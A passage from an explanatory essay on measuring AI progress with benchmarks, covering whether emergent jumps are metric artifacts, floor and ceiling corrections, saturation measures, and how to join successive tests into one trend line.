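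The 92% is less damning than it sounds, because it depends partly on how often BIG-Bench tasks use those two rules. It is more telling that many tasks have several metrics and the jumps failed to appear under the others. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn about multiple comparisons. With some 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families, a few series will look like jumps by chance. (They put the number of combinations at about a million, but those figures multiply to 88,000.)

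Wei and colleagues had already tested metrics that give partial credit. On three BIG-Bench tasks that ask for written answers, the jump appeared under every metric the benchmark offered, including BLEU and ROUGE, which reward overlap with a model answer. They concluded that exact match was not a complete explanation. But these metrics can also give little credit to partly correct answers. BLEU takes a geometric mean over matching sequences of one to four words, so an answer with no matching four-word sequence can score zero no matter how many single words are right. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, both BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, a version of ROUGE, fell steeply when the error rate per token rose only slightly.

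The researchers also produced jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. One family of networks compressed small photographs and rebuilt them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Counting only the images whose error was below a cut-off made the ability seem to appear suddenly. Networks that classified handwritten characters improved gradually when each character counted separately, and abruptly when they got credit only for classifying a whole set correctly. These experiments show that a scoring rule is enough to create a jump, but not that scoring rules created every jump in language models, a conclusion the paper disclaims.

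### Why multiple-choice scores are harder to explain

The p^L argument does not cover multiple-choice questions, where the answer may be a single letter. Wei and colleagues pointed out before the dispute started that several of the jumps they reported were on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get wrong.

Multiple-choice grading also has a threshold. Schaeffer and others describe the calculation in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). The model's log likelihoods are converted into probabilities for the listed options, and the most probable option is scored 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. These steps make accuracy harder to predict. Suppose the probability of the correct option rises from 2% to 20% while that of a wrong one rises from 3% to 30%. The model has learned a good deal, perhaps about the format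 of the answer, but its score is still 0. If the correct option then rises to 31% while the wrong one stays at 30%, the score becomes 1.

When a question is marked only right or wrong, its mark must flip from wrong to right in one step, but a benchmark's average jumps only if many questions flip at about the same point. This can happen when they all depend on one skill, such as answering multiple-choice questions with a letter.

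Wei and colleagues found that, on three multiple-choice tasks, the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options moved together for smaller models and diverged at the scale where accuracy began to rise sharply. Accuracy depends more on the gap between the options, so an analyst who tracks only the probability of the right option can draw a smooth line through a period in which the model gets no better at choosing.

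### A threshold in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues made the strongest case that some thresholds remain when the metric changes. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted scores on 12 tests against pre-training loss (the average of −ln p over the training text) instead of model size. Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores.

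Scores improved from the start on eight of the tests. On MMLU, the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval, the arithmetic test GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K, scores stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score is the sum of the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the right answer (1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest), so lower is better. The turning point remained under both measures.

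The Brier score improved somewhat before the threshold, but Du and colleagues explain why this need not reflect greater ability. On a four-option test, a model that always gives 100% to option A, without reading the question, has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives 25% to each option has 0.75. The second model is better calibrated but knows nothing more, so only scores below 0.75 show any ability to answer.

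Du and colleagues make the same criticism of an experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, in which the LaMDA models' jumps on four BIG-Bench tasks disappeared under the Brier score. Judging by the size of the published values, they suspect that the scores were divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest model did better than guessing, and the smooth line below it shows smaller models approaching chance performance. The point about the baseline holds even if they are wrong about the division.

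The flat MMLU scores before the threshold at 2.2 could still hide early progress. With 14,042 questions, the standard error at 25% is about 0.4 points, so the scores are flat to within a point or so. But on a logistic curve that rises from 25% to 100%, every ability more than 4.3 logits below the midpoint also gives a score within one point of guessing. The probability of the correct option has the same floor, so it can hide early progress even though it is a continuous measure. Du and colleagues used only exact match for GSM8K, so the original objection still applies there.

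Their chart also shows that scores start to climb at the threshold but rise gradually as the loss falls further, rather than jumping. Forecasters still can't predict this climb from models that score at chance on MMLU, and that unpredictability was a large part of the original claim about emergence. But a gradual climb is a weaker finding than an ability that appears suddenly.

A better test would use a measure without a floor or a ceiling. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) comes closer. It uses pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measures the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the other. For most grammatical phenomena, this margin generally rose over the same stretch of training as accuracy did, while the overall training loss fell smoothly and could not be used to tell when each phenomenon would improve. So the accuracy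 gains did not come only from the margin crossing a threshold, though the margin may still have risen gradually over that period.

### When only a perfect answer counts

The objection to exact match can also be overstated, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and a program with one wrong token may not run. Wei and colleagues regarded exact match as the only sensible metric for tasks such as unscrambling a word. Edit distance counts errors in the first and last digits equally, though a wrong last digit might cost a bookkeeper a dollar and a wrong first digit thousands.

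Between years 1 and 3 of the running example, a user whose work needs ten correct tokens in a row goes from succeeding once in a thousand attempts to five times in six. A chart of exact match correctly shows this real change in usefulness, but it is a mistake to infer from it that ability sped up. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want, and they knew of no study of whether human judgments of quality have such thresholds.

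Softer measures can also hide a real jump in ability. Suppose each answer has ten digits, nine of them easy and one that requires carrying. A model that never carries gets 90% of the digits right but none of the answers. If it suddenly learns to carry, exact match goes from 0 to 100%, per-token accuracy from 90 to 100%, and edit distance from 1 to 0. The softer measures make the change look minor because they average it with the nine digits that didn't change.

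Schaeffer and colleagues assume that token errors are independent, which they say is untrue but close enough for their data. When the assumption fails, the same per-token accuracy can produce very different exact-match scores. At a per-token accuracy of 90%, independent errors give an exact-match score of 35% on ten-token answers. At that same accuracy, the score is 0 if every answer contains exactly one error, and 90% if all the errors fall in a tenth of the answers.

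### Jumps that depend on the random seed

Nearly all the charts in this dispute show one training run per model size. Before training, developers set a model's parameters to random values, and the seed that fixes those values can determine whether the model learns a skill. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested the seed's effect by training small models on addition with hundreds of different seeds. The training problems had up to 35 digits and the test problems had 40, so the models had to generalise to longer numbers.

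At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that mostly failed and one that mostly succeeded. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy rose gradually, but the most common result, which a single run is likely to show, jumped from low to high. Zhao and colleagues could get either a smooth trend or a sudden one from the same data and settings by choosing the seed. The clearest pair they show is from a counting task.

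Suppose that at five successive model sizes, 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of training runs succeed, and that a successful run scores 80% and a failed one scores 0. The average scores are then 8, 24, 40, 56 and 72%, which form a straight line. Anyone who trains one model per size sees only scores of 0 and 80%, and needs more runs to reveal the linear trend because no transform of those scores can recover it.

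To check whether exact match had created the two clusters, Zhao and colleagues replaced it with a continuous error measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer. The clusters remained. One change was also sudden across the whole population of runs. Models with fewer than three layers, or with only one attention head per layer (a component that selects which earlier tokens to use), never generalised, but a cluster of successful runs appeared as soon as they reached three layers or two heads. That minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a chart of single runs would put the threshold too high.

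They then tested Qwen2.5, a real language model family. Training many models from scratch would have cost too much, so they reset the final layers of existing models to random values 80 times and trained them further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero. With 10%, they split into one group scoring near zero and another scoring 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 reached about the guessing rate or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached that level with only 10% MMLU questions. At 10%, the smaller model's results also formed two clusters when measured by loss, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001).

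This is good evidence that continuous metrics do not always remove the jump. It is weaker evidence of a jump in knowledge, because the lower group scored below the guessing rate by failing to give valid multiple-choice answers. The groups differed mainly in whether they could use the answer format. Resetting layers is also only a stand-in for independent training runs, and the models are tiny by current standards.

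Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models as new abilities appeared. They used Pythia, a set of public models with copies saved throughout training, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it. At each of the two largest sizes, all ten models learned it, but at different times. The probability of the correct next token stayed very low and then shot up between one saved copy and the next.

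A probability chart cannot show how sudden the jump was, because a hundredfold rise from 0.01% to 1% is invisible on it. But the researchers had evidence that does not depend on the vertical axis. They took the attention patterns, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, from the copy of the model saved just after the jump and inserted them into the copy saved just before it. Doing this for up to 16 attention heads recovered most of the gain. The jump therefore coincided with a specific change inside the model, although the patterns might have formed over several hundred training steps.

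Baherwani and colleagues tracked the loss directly in an artificial task, where a small model had to compute 16 output bits, each from three input bits. The total loss fell in steps separated by long plateaus, and at each step the model learned one of the 16 rules. Averaging such steps over thousands of skills learned at different times would produce a smooth curve, so overall loss can fall smoothly while individual skills improve suddenly.

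### What a change of scale can settle

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism. Transforming the published scores on a particular chart helps only a little in answering that question. Every transform in section 2 is continuous between 0 and 100%, so a true break in the score remains a break in logits or log scores. A smooth curve can also fit any handful of points as well as a broken one. If a sharp upturn in raw points becomes a straight line in logits, the chart no longer supports a claim that progress changed pace, but it doesn't establish that progress was steady.

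Rescoring the original answers can show more about what caused a jump. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a test of whether exact match accounts for it. Researchers score models of several sizes by both exact match and a continuous measure, fit a curve to the continuous measure below the threshold, and use it to predict where exact match will rise sharply. In the running example, the logit line through years 1 and 2 gives a per-token accuracy of 98.2% in year 3, as in section 2, and so an exact-match score of 83%. If the model scores about 83%, the jump from 28% needs no further explanation. If it scores 95% while per-token accuracy stays on the line, its errors have begun to cluster in fewer answers. If per-token accuracy leaves the line, the change is not an artifact of exact match.

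*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also recommends separating easy questions from hard ones and varying the prompts, since a mixture of questions can produce a threshold that neither group shows on its own. It advises researchers to look for measures of the model's internals that change before the visible jump.

People who draw long trend lines can seldom do any of this, because they usually have only one percentage per model, from one training run, with no record of the individual answers. They can still find out how long the answers are and how many questions the test has. On a test of long answers marked by exact match, steady progress in ability would produce a run of zeros followed by a steep rise, so the first score above zero does not show when the ability began. The date of that score depends on the length of the answers and the number of questions, as well as on the models.

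## Correcting for the floor and the ceiling

The transforms in section 2 assume that scores can range from 0 to 100%. On many tests the floor is higher or the ceiling is lower, and an analyst who ignores either limit will misjudge progress near that limit.

### Rescaling the score

With all three quantities as fractions, the correction is

p′ = (p − floor)/(ceiling − floor)

The rescaled score p′ is 0 at the floor and 1 at the ceiling. Applying section 1's logistic curve to p′ gives

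p = floor + (ceiling − floor) · σ(a(C − D))

Psychometricians call this the four-parameter logistic curve, because each test now has a floor and a ceiling as well as a difficulty and a slope. The odds of p′ are (p − floor)/(ceiling − p), so the corrected logit is

ln((p − floor)/(ceiling − p))

Suppose a model knows the answers to some questions on a four-option test and guesses on the rest. If it knows 6.7% of the answers, it scores 30%, and if it knows 20%, it scores 40%. Its knowledge has tripled, but its raw score has risen by only a third. The gain is 0.44 logits without the correction for guessing and 1.25 with it. In the running example, where a year of progress adds 2 logits, the uncorrected gain equals less than three months of progress, and the corrected gain equals seven and a half months.

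If wrong answer keys put another test's ceiling at 95%, a model that goes from 90% to 94% cuts its avoidable errors from 5 points to 1. The gain is 0.55 logits uncorrected, or about three months of progress, and 1.65 logits corrected, or about ten months. The correction also magnifies noise. One more right answer in 100, from 93 to 94, adds 0.70 logits with the correction and 0.16 without it.

The correction for guessing is crude because models often have partial knowledge. A model that can rule out two of the four options on every question, but never knows which of the other two is right, scores 50%. Its corrected score is one third, the same as if it knew a third of the answers and guessed at random on the rest.

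### A misjudged ceiling bends the line

Suppose that test A from the running example really has a ceiling of 95%. Ability still rises by one unit a year, and the scores in years 0 to 4 are 11.3, 47.5, 83.7, 93.3 and 94.8%. The yearly gains in logits depend on the ceiling the analyst assumes:

| Assumed ceiling | Year 0 to 1 | Year 1 to 2 | Year 2 to 3 | Year 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.96 | 1.73 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
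| 95% (correct) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 94.8% | 2.00 | 2.01 | 2.11 | 3.78 |
| 94% | 2.01 | 2.07 | 2.79 | Score above the ceiling |

Setting the ceiling too high creates a false slowdown. Setting it too low creates a false surge, and an error of a fifth of a point nearly doubles the last year's apparent gain. The first year's gain hardly changes in any row, so the mistake is hard to detect from early data.

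Ignoring the floor distorts gains at low scores. If test A had four options and a ceiling of 100%, but the analyst took plain logits, the yearly gains would be 1.18, 1.81, 1.97 and 2.00, so steady progress would seem to speed up.

### Clamping, trimming, censoring and estimating

Even with the right limits, the analyst must decide how to handle scores close to them. Clamping replaces any score beyond a cut-off with the cut-off. Section 2 showed how much the position of the cut-off matters for perfect scores. A cut-off well inside the range distorts the trend more. If an analyst clamps the original test A, which has a ceiling of 100%, at 95%, the yearly gains become 2.00, 2.00, 0.94 and 0, and the line reaches a plateau created by the clamping.

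Trimming drops the extreme scores. Ho and colleagues kept only scores between 5 and 95% in the simulated data they used to test whether their method could detect an acceleration. Trimming real scores introduces a small bias, because which results stay depends partly on luck. A model with a true success rate of 94% on a 100-question test scores above 95% about 28% of the time. Dropping those results lowers its average score from 94% to 92.9%.

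Losing bridge models is a bigger problem. In the running example, test A gives scores between 5% and 95% for abilities from −0.47 to 2.47, and test B does so for abilities from 2.53 to 5.47. The two ranges don't overlap, so no model will have usable scores on both tests, however many models the analyst collects.

Censoring keeps the extreme scores but treats them as bounds, so 98% becomes "above 95%". The year 2 model scores 88% on test A, which implies an ability of 2. It scores below 5% on test B, which implies that test B's difficulty is above 3.47. The year 3 model scores above 95% on test A, which implies an ability above 2.47. It scores 12% on test B, which implies a difficulty one unit above the model's ability, so again above 3.47. Test B's true difficulty is 4, but neither model's scores set an upper limit on it, even if the analyst knows both tests' slopes.

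Using the exact scores of 98% and 2% would give a precise join, but only by assuming that the curve stays logistic near its ends, and there is little evidence for that (section 1). An analyst who doesn't want to rely on this assumption can leave the join open-ended.

The remaining option is to estimate the floor and ceiling along with the difficulty and slope. This works badly until several models have scored close to those limits. On the version of test A with a 95% ceiling, the first three scores are 11.3, 47.5 and 83.7%. A curve with a 100% ceiling and a slightly gentler slope passes within 2 points of all three, well within the noise of a 100-question test. But it predicts 99.5% for year 4, whereas the true curve gives 94.8%.

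If later scores bunch at 94 or 95%, the benchmark may have a ceiling there, or ability may have stalled. Someone has to read the questions to tell which.

### How Epoch treats the limits

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) builds an index from WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working machine-learning code without external tools. Some of its questions have a substantial guessing rate, and some have a maximum below 100%. For each question, Epoch takes both limits from the benchmark and computes

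p′ = max(0, (raw score − guessing rate)/(maximum − guessing rate))

If guessing gives 50% and the maximum is 90%, a raw score of 60% becomes 25% after rescaling, and a raw score of 45% becomes −12.5%, which is clipped to 0. Clipping makes sense because a logistic curve cannot produce a negative score, but it makes the noise one-sided, since only scores below the guessing rate are changed. On a test of 100 four-option questions, a model that only guesses would average about 2% after rescaling and clipping.

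Epoch then fits a logistic curve for each question by minimising the squared error, since the rescaled values are fractions and not simply right or wrong. Squared error penalises a miss of 4 points equally anywhere on the scale. Between 46 and 50% such a miss is 0.16 logits, while between 1 and 5% it is 1.65. The fit therefore pays little attention to distances near the limits, which protects it from noise there but also means that those scores do little to determine ability. (This index was the only one of four in the analysis that showed no acceleration, a result that section 9 takes up.)

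The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, uses a similar rescaling. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, a page of the index's documentation, the rescaling sets the guessing rate to 0 and, where a benchmark has a known error rate, sets the maximum possible score to 1. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds that the scores are then clamped to between 0.1 and 99.9%. A model enters the index only if at least four of its rescaled scores lie between 10 and 90%, but it keeps all its scores, even the extreme ones. This is gentler than trimming, because a model with enough mid-range scores can still link an easy test to a hard one.

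The index also assumes that noise shrinks near 0% and 100%, with a standard deviation of 2s√(m(1 − m)), where m is the expected score and s is the noise at 50%. If s is 10 points, the noise at 98% is 2.8 points. In logits, however, the noise grows from 0.4 at 50% to 1.4 at 98%, so the same distance in logits counts for less in the fit near the ceiling than in the middle.

### Why new tests look too hard

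When a hard test comes out, nearly every model scores close to zero, so the scores are little help in estimating its difficulty. On test B in year 2, the expected score is 1.8%, whether the test has a difficulty of 4 and a slope of 2, a difficulty of 6 and a slope of 1, or a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 4. Scores from weaker models could in principle distinguish these cases, but they would be a small fraction of a percent, which a 100-question test cannot measure.

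Even if the analyst knows the slope, chance errors are lopsided. These are the difficulties that an analyst would infer from the year 2 model if the slope were 2 and scores of zero were clamped to 0.1%:

| Right answers out of 100 | Chance of this result | Inferred difficulty of test B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 5.45 |
| 1 | 30% | 4.30 |
| 2 | 27% | 3.95 |
| 3 | 16% | 3.74 |
| 4 | 7% | 3.59 |

The true difficulty is 4. Bad luck can raise the estimate by nearly 1.5 units, while good luck seldom lowers it by more than half a unit. The average estimate over all possible results is about 4.2. Without the clamp, a score of zero would set no upper limit on the estimate.

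This lopsidedness fits Ho and colleagues' suspicion (section 1) that their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are too high. Their error bars are also much wider for those benchmarks. The bias can also go the other way, because a clamp at 0.1% makes a test look too easy if the true score is well below that.

An overstated difficulty can distort the trend line later. If an analyst fixed test B's difficulty at 5.45, the first model to score 50% on it would get an ability of 5.45 instead of 4, and the line would surge after the join. Refitting the whole series once better scores arrive would remove most of the surge but would also change estimates that were already published.

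### Faulty questions as ceilings

SWE-bench Verified is a test of 500 real software problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the code from before it was fixed, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in early 2026, reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and asks whether the remaining failures came from the models or the dataset.

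OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its model o3 had not reliably solved in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI had already tried to remove this kind of fault when it created the Verified set in 2024, by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that models had failed and where faults were most likely. Applying it to the whole test would put the ceiling at 40.6%, half of what models had already scored. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If none of those were solvable and all the others were sound, the ceiling would be 83.6%.

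With a ceiling of 83.6%, the six months' gain from 74.9 to 80.9% is 1.25 logits, compared with 0.35 if the ceiling is 100%, so the slowdown may have been partly an artifact. But the 83.6% is only a rough estimate. The ceiling would be lower if the audit missed some faulty problems or if any of the other 362 problems are faulty. It could be higher for a model that saw the original fixes in training, because that model can pass tests that reject every other correct solution. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that scores increasingly reflected exposure to the projects behind the benchmark.

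FrontierMath, the set of very hard math problems, had even more faults. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338 in the set, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The reference site systems-analysis.ru reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

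This audit covered the whole benchmark, so its error rate is a better guide to the ceiling. Epoch AI rescales the old scores in the ECI using error rates of 43% for Tiers 1 to 3 and 40% for Tier 4, the hardest set. That implies ceilings of 57% and 60%, so an old score of 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 becomes 88%. Without the correction, the test would seem harder than it was, because a model halfway to the 57% ceiling would score only 28.5%.

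An error rate gives the ceiling only if no model can get a faulty problem marked right. But a problem with a typo may still be solvable, and some errors are less serious than a wrong reference answer. If only the third of problems with fatal errors were unsolvable, the ceiling would be 67%, and the old score of 50% would become 75%. The choice of ceiling shifts that model's corrected score by 0.87 logits, or about five months of progress in the running example.

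According to backlist's news digest *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the correction raised scores across the board but left the rankings broadly similar. Removing a low ceiling should have this effect. A chart that continued the old scores with the new ones would show a jump in June 2026 caused by the correction rather than by better models. If a model has results on both versions, the ECI uses only the new one.

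### Measuring saturation

Researchers can also look for saturation in the scores themselves. Akhtar and colleagues, whose count of 29 saturated benchmarks out of 60 appeared in section 1, compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅. They estimate the noise in the difference as

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/√n)

where n is the number of questions, and define

saturation index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅)/SE)²)

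The index is 1 if the two scores are equal and falls toward 0 as the gap grows. The researchers call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 14 reached the very high level.

Akhtar and colleagues use √n in the formula, where the standard formula has n, to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88% on 10,000 questions. The index is 0.82, so the test counts as highly saturated. With n in the formula, the gap would be 4.5 standard errors and the index would be almost zero. A very large test can therefore have a high index because the leading models' scores are close, even though it can still separate them.

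The labels can also mislead in the other direction. An index of 0.7 requires a gap of less than 0.6 standard errors between the top models. By the usual 95% criterion, the models are indistinguishable even at a gap of 1.96 standard errors, but the index there is only 0.02 and the label is "low".

When Akhtar and colleagues replaced √n with n, the ranking of benchmarks stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept their label. Comparing the best model with the third-best instead of the fifth gave the same correlation, and 48.3% kept their label. The count of 29 therefore depends more on these settings than the ranking does.

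Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measures saturation by how close scores are to 100%. He fitted an ability scale to 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks to study how fast AI prices have fallen for a given quality. For each month, he takes the top tenth, by ability, of the models released by then, and calls a benchmark saturated once at least half of them score within 5 points of 100%. Only three benchmarks qualify: HellaSwag, a test of common sense, in 2023; the hardest level of MATH in 2025; and a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition in 2026. The number falls to one with a margin of 2 points and rises to six with a margin of 10.

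Three out of 64 is a much smaller share than 29 out of 60, and the definitions explain much of the difference. Akhtar and colleagues' formula contains no ceiling, so it counts a test as saturated even if the leading models are all stuck at 40%. Zhu's measure puts every ceiling at 100%, so a test with a real ceiling below 95% can never count as saturated. That excludes MMLU, which had a ceiling of 94% on Krakauer's curve in section 1. Rescaling scores to each test's ceiling before applying the 5-point margin would fix this, if the ceilings could be estimated reliably.

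Zhu found that ability estimates are most precise for the strongest models, though he had expected saturation to make them least precise. The median standard error falls from 0.187 in the least able fifth of the models to 0.084 in the most able fifth. The main reason is that developers and leaderboards test frontier models on more benchmarks. Differences in ability alone explain about 13% of the variation in standard errors, and adding the number of scores per model raises this to 69%.

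This doesn't show that tests stay informative near their ceilings. Zhu fits a straight line to logits and gives every score the same error, 0.449 logits. In his model, a score of 99% is as informative as one of 50%, so saturation cannot widen the standard errors, as he points out. Section 2 showed that sampling noise in logits grows near the ceiling, so his standard errors are probably too small for frontier models whose scores are mostly near the top. Older models do have fewer scores, though. The median standard error is 0.197 for models released in 2024, about twice the 0.097 for those released in 2026, so the earlier part of a trend line drawn on this scale is less certain.

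## Deciding when a test enters and leaves the series

Correcting a score for its floor and ceiling puts it on a better scale, but a score near either limit still gives little information about ability. Anyone building a long series has to decide when a test's results start to count, when they stop, and how to connect one test to the next.

### Entry, exit and overlap

The S-curve suggests admitting a test once models have left its floor, retiring it before they reach its ceiling, and keeping an overlap in which both the old test and the new one are informative. By the error formula in section 1, each question gives 19% as much information about ability at a score of 5% or 95% as at 50%, and only 4% as much at 1% or 99%. Limits of 5% and 95% are therefore reasonable, though there is no sharp change at those scores.

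Luck can trigger the entry rule too early. A model with a true success rate of 4% on a 100-question test scores above 5% about 21% of the time. If five such models take the test, the chance that at least one does is 70%. Waiting for a second model to score above 5%, or retesting the first, makes a premature entry less likely.

Akhtar and colleagues advise designers to decide in advance how they will revise or retire a test once the leading models become statistically indistinguishable. A series should also require that scores be near the test's ceiling before dropping it, because models can bunch together far below that point. Akhtar and colleagues point out that such a test may start separating models again after developers change how they build them. Retiring it early would remove a plateau that may have been real.

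How much the useful ranges of two tests overlap depends on how far apart the tests are in difficulty. The useful ranges of tests A and B don't meet (section 4), but a third test with difficulty 2.5 would close the gap. The year 2 model would score 88% on test A and 27% on the middle test, and the year 3 model would score 73% on the middle test and 12% on test B.

With a middle test, the join no longer relies on scores of 98% and 2%, where the assumed curve matters most. The middle test hardly reduces the random error, though. With 100 questions per test and known slopes, the error in the distance between A and B is 0.54 logits through the middle test and 0.58 if the analyst compares the same two models directly on A and B. Both are equivalent to a little over three months of progress.

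Any model whose ability falls in the overlap can serve as a bridge, even if it never held a record. A small, cheap model released years later can work.

### Three ways to join two tests

Suppose an analyst uses test A up to year 2 and test B from year 3. The table shows four versions of the resulting line. Both level matches use the year 3 model, which scores 98% on test A and 12% on test B.

| Year | Hard switch | Level match by adding 86 points | Level match by multiplying by 8.2 | Joint fit (ability) |
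|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 2 | 88 | 88 | 88 | 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 98 | 98 | 3 |
| 4 | 50 | 136 | 412 | 4 |
| 5 | 88 | 174 | 726 | 5 |

A hard switch plots the new scores after the old ones. Here the error is obvious, because the line falls by 76 points while the models improve. It is harder to notice when the two versions have similar averages. The company Artificial Analysis ranks models by an Intelligence Index that combines several tests. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 on version 4.3 of the index. On version 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), Astra has 57 and Fable 5.1 has 49. A chart that joined the two versions would show Astra gaining 4 points and Fable 5.1 losing 4. No single constant could convert the old scores into the new ones, because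 two equal scores became unequal.

Level matching shifts or multiplies the new series so that it meets the old one at a chosen date. A shift leaves the slopes different. In year 3, test A's score rises by 3.5 points per unit of ability and test B's by 21, so the joined line becomes six times as steep at the join, although the models improve at the same rate before and after. If the analyst matches the levels in year 2 instead, the line becomes one-sixth as steep. Multiplying is worse, because it enlarges test B's gains as well as raising its level. The multiplier also depends heavily on the date, and would be 49 in year 2.

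Taking logits first fixes this only if the tests have the same slope. Suppose test B had a slope of 1 instead of 2. Its logits in years 3, 4 and 5 would be −1, 0 and 1. Adding 5 to each to match test A in year 3 gives a joined line of −2, 0, 2, 4, 5 and 6, so the rate of progress seems to halve after year 3.

One bridge model is enough to set the level, but estimating the slope takes at least two, preferably far apart in ability. The models from years 2 and 3 differ by 2 logits on test A and by 1 logit on this flatter test B, which gives a slope between the tests of 0.5. But with 100 questions per test, the standard error of that slope is about 0.3, so the data are also consistent with a slope of 1.

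A joint fit estimates the abilities of all the models and the difficulties and slopes of all the tests together. It uses every shared result and can give noisy ones less weight, but it needs overlap as much as the other methods do. If nobody ran the early models on test B or the later ones on test A, the only data would be the early models' scores of 12, 50 and 88% on test A and the later models' identical scores on test B. A difficulty of 4 for test B, with later abilities of 3, 4 and 5, would fit perfectly. So would a difficulty of 10, with abilities of 9, 10 and 11. Software may still return an answer, but its starting assumptions determine the gap between the two tests' difficulties.

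### How short the useful window has become

FrontierMath Tier 4 went from near its floor to its ceiling in 14 months. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 量子位 (QbitAI). GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, a figure also reported in Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*. Astra then solved the last problem no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

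The first score comes from the original 50 problems and the second from the corrected set of 43. Epoch AI's error rate implies a ceiling of 60% on the original version (section 4), and adjusting for it raises the first score from 5% to about 8%. The gain is then 6.1 logits, slightly more than the 5.9 logits between 5% and 95%. The frontier crossed a whole useful range in just over a year, compared with nearly three years in the running example.

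Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, have risen even faster. The best score was 0.50% when the non-profit ARC Prize released the test in March 2026. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for Astra on the Standard harness. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game, and this one lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* still reported that result in October.

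On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% on ARC Prize's other harness, the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Whether the test has saturated therefore depends on the harness. On the Standard harness, raising the model's reasoning effort from medium to maximum lifts the score from 38.6% to 62.7%. On the Provider Adapter, scores across the same settings range from 98.4% to 99.9%, and the maximum setting scores slightly lower than the setting two steps below it.

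Entry and exit rules should apply to a test together with its harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that keeping the reasoning and condensing the history had tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A series that changed harness that month would have shown a large jump in scores without a new model.

Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* estimates that most benchmarks last months and very good ones a year or two. Short lives are not entirely new. Esposito and Zhang cite SuperGLUE, a 2019 set of language tests on which models passed the human level within 18 months.

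Designers have responded by making new tests harder. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) regards a benchmark as already dead if the top model scores 80% at launch, and recommends a starting score of 0.1% to 10%. It also quotes Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, who goes further and suggests questions so hard that models would still score zero after a threefold improvement.

A lower starting score delays the period when a test is useful but barely lengthens it. In the running example, where the frontier rises 2 logits a year, a test that starts at 10% is useful immediately and for the next 2.6 years. One that starts at 0.1% gives almost no information for two years and is then useful for 2.9 years. Only a wider spread of question difficulties would make the useful period much longer.

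The window can also close early if the low starting score has a trivial cause. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 argues that designers should list all the ways someone could raise launch scores instead of trying to minimise them, because developers will find the easiest way. The harness settings on ARC-AGI-3 fit that warning.

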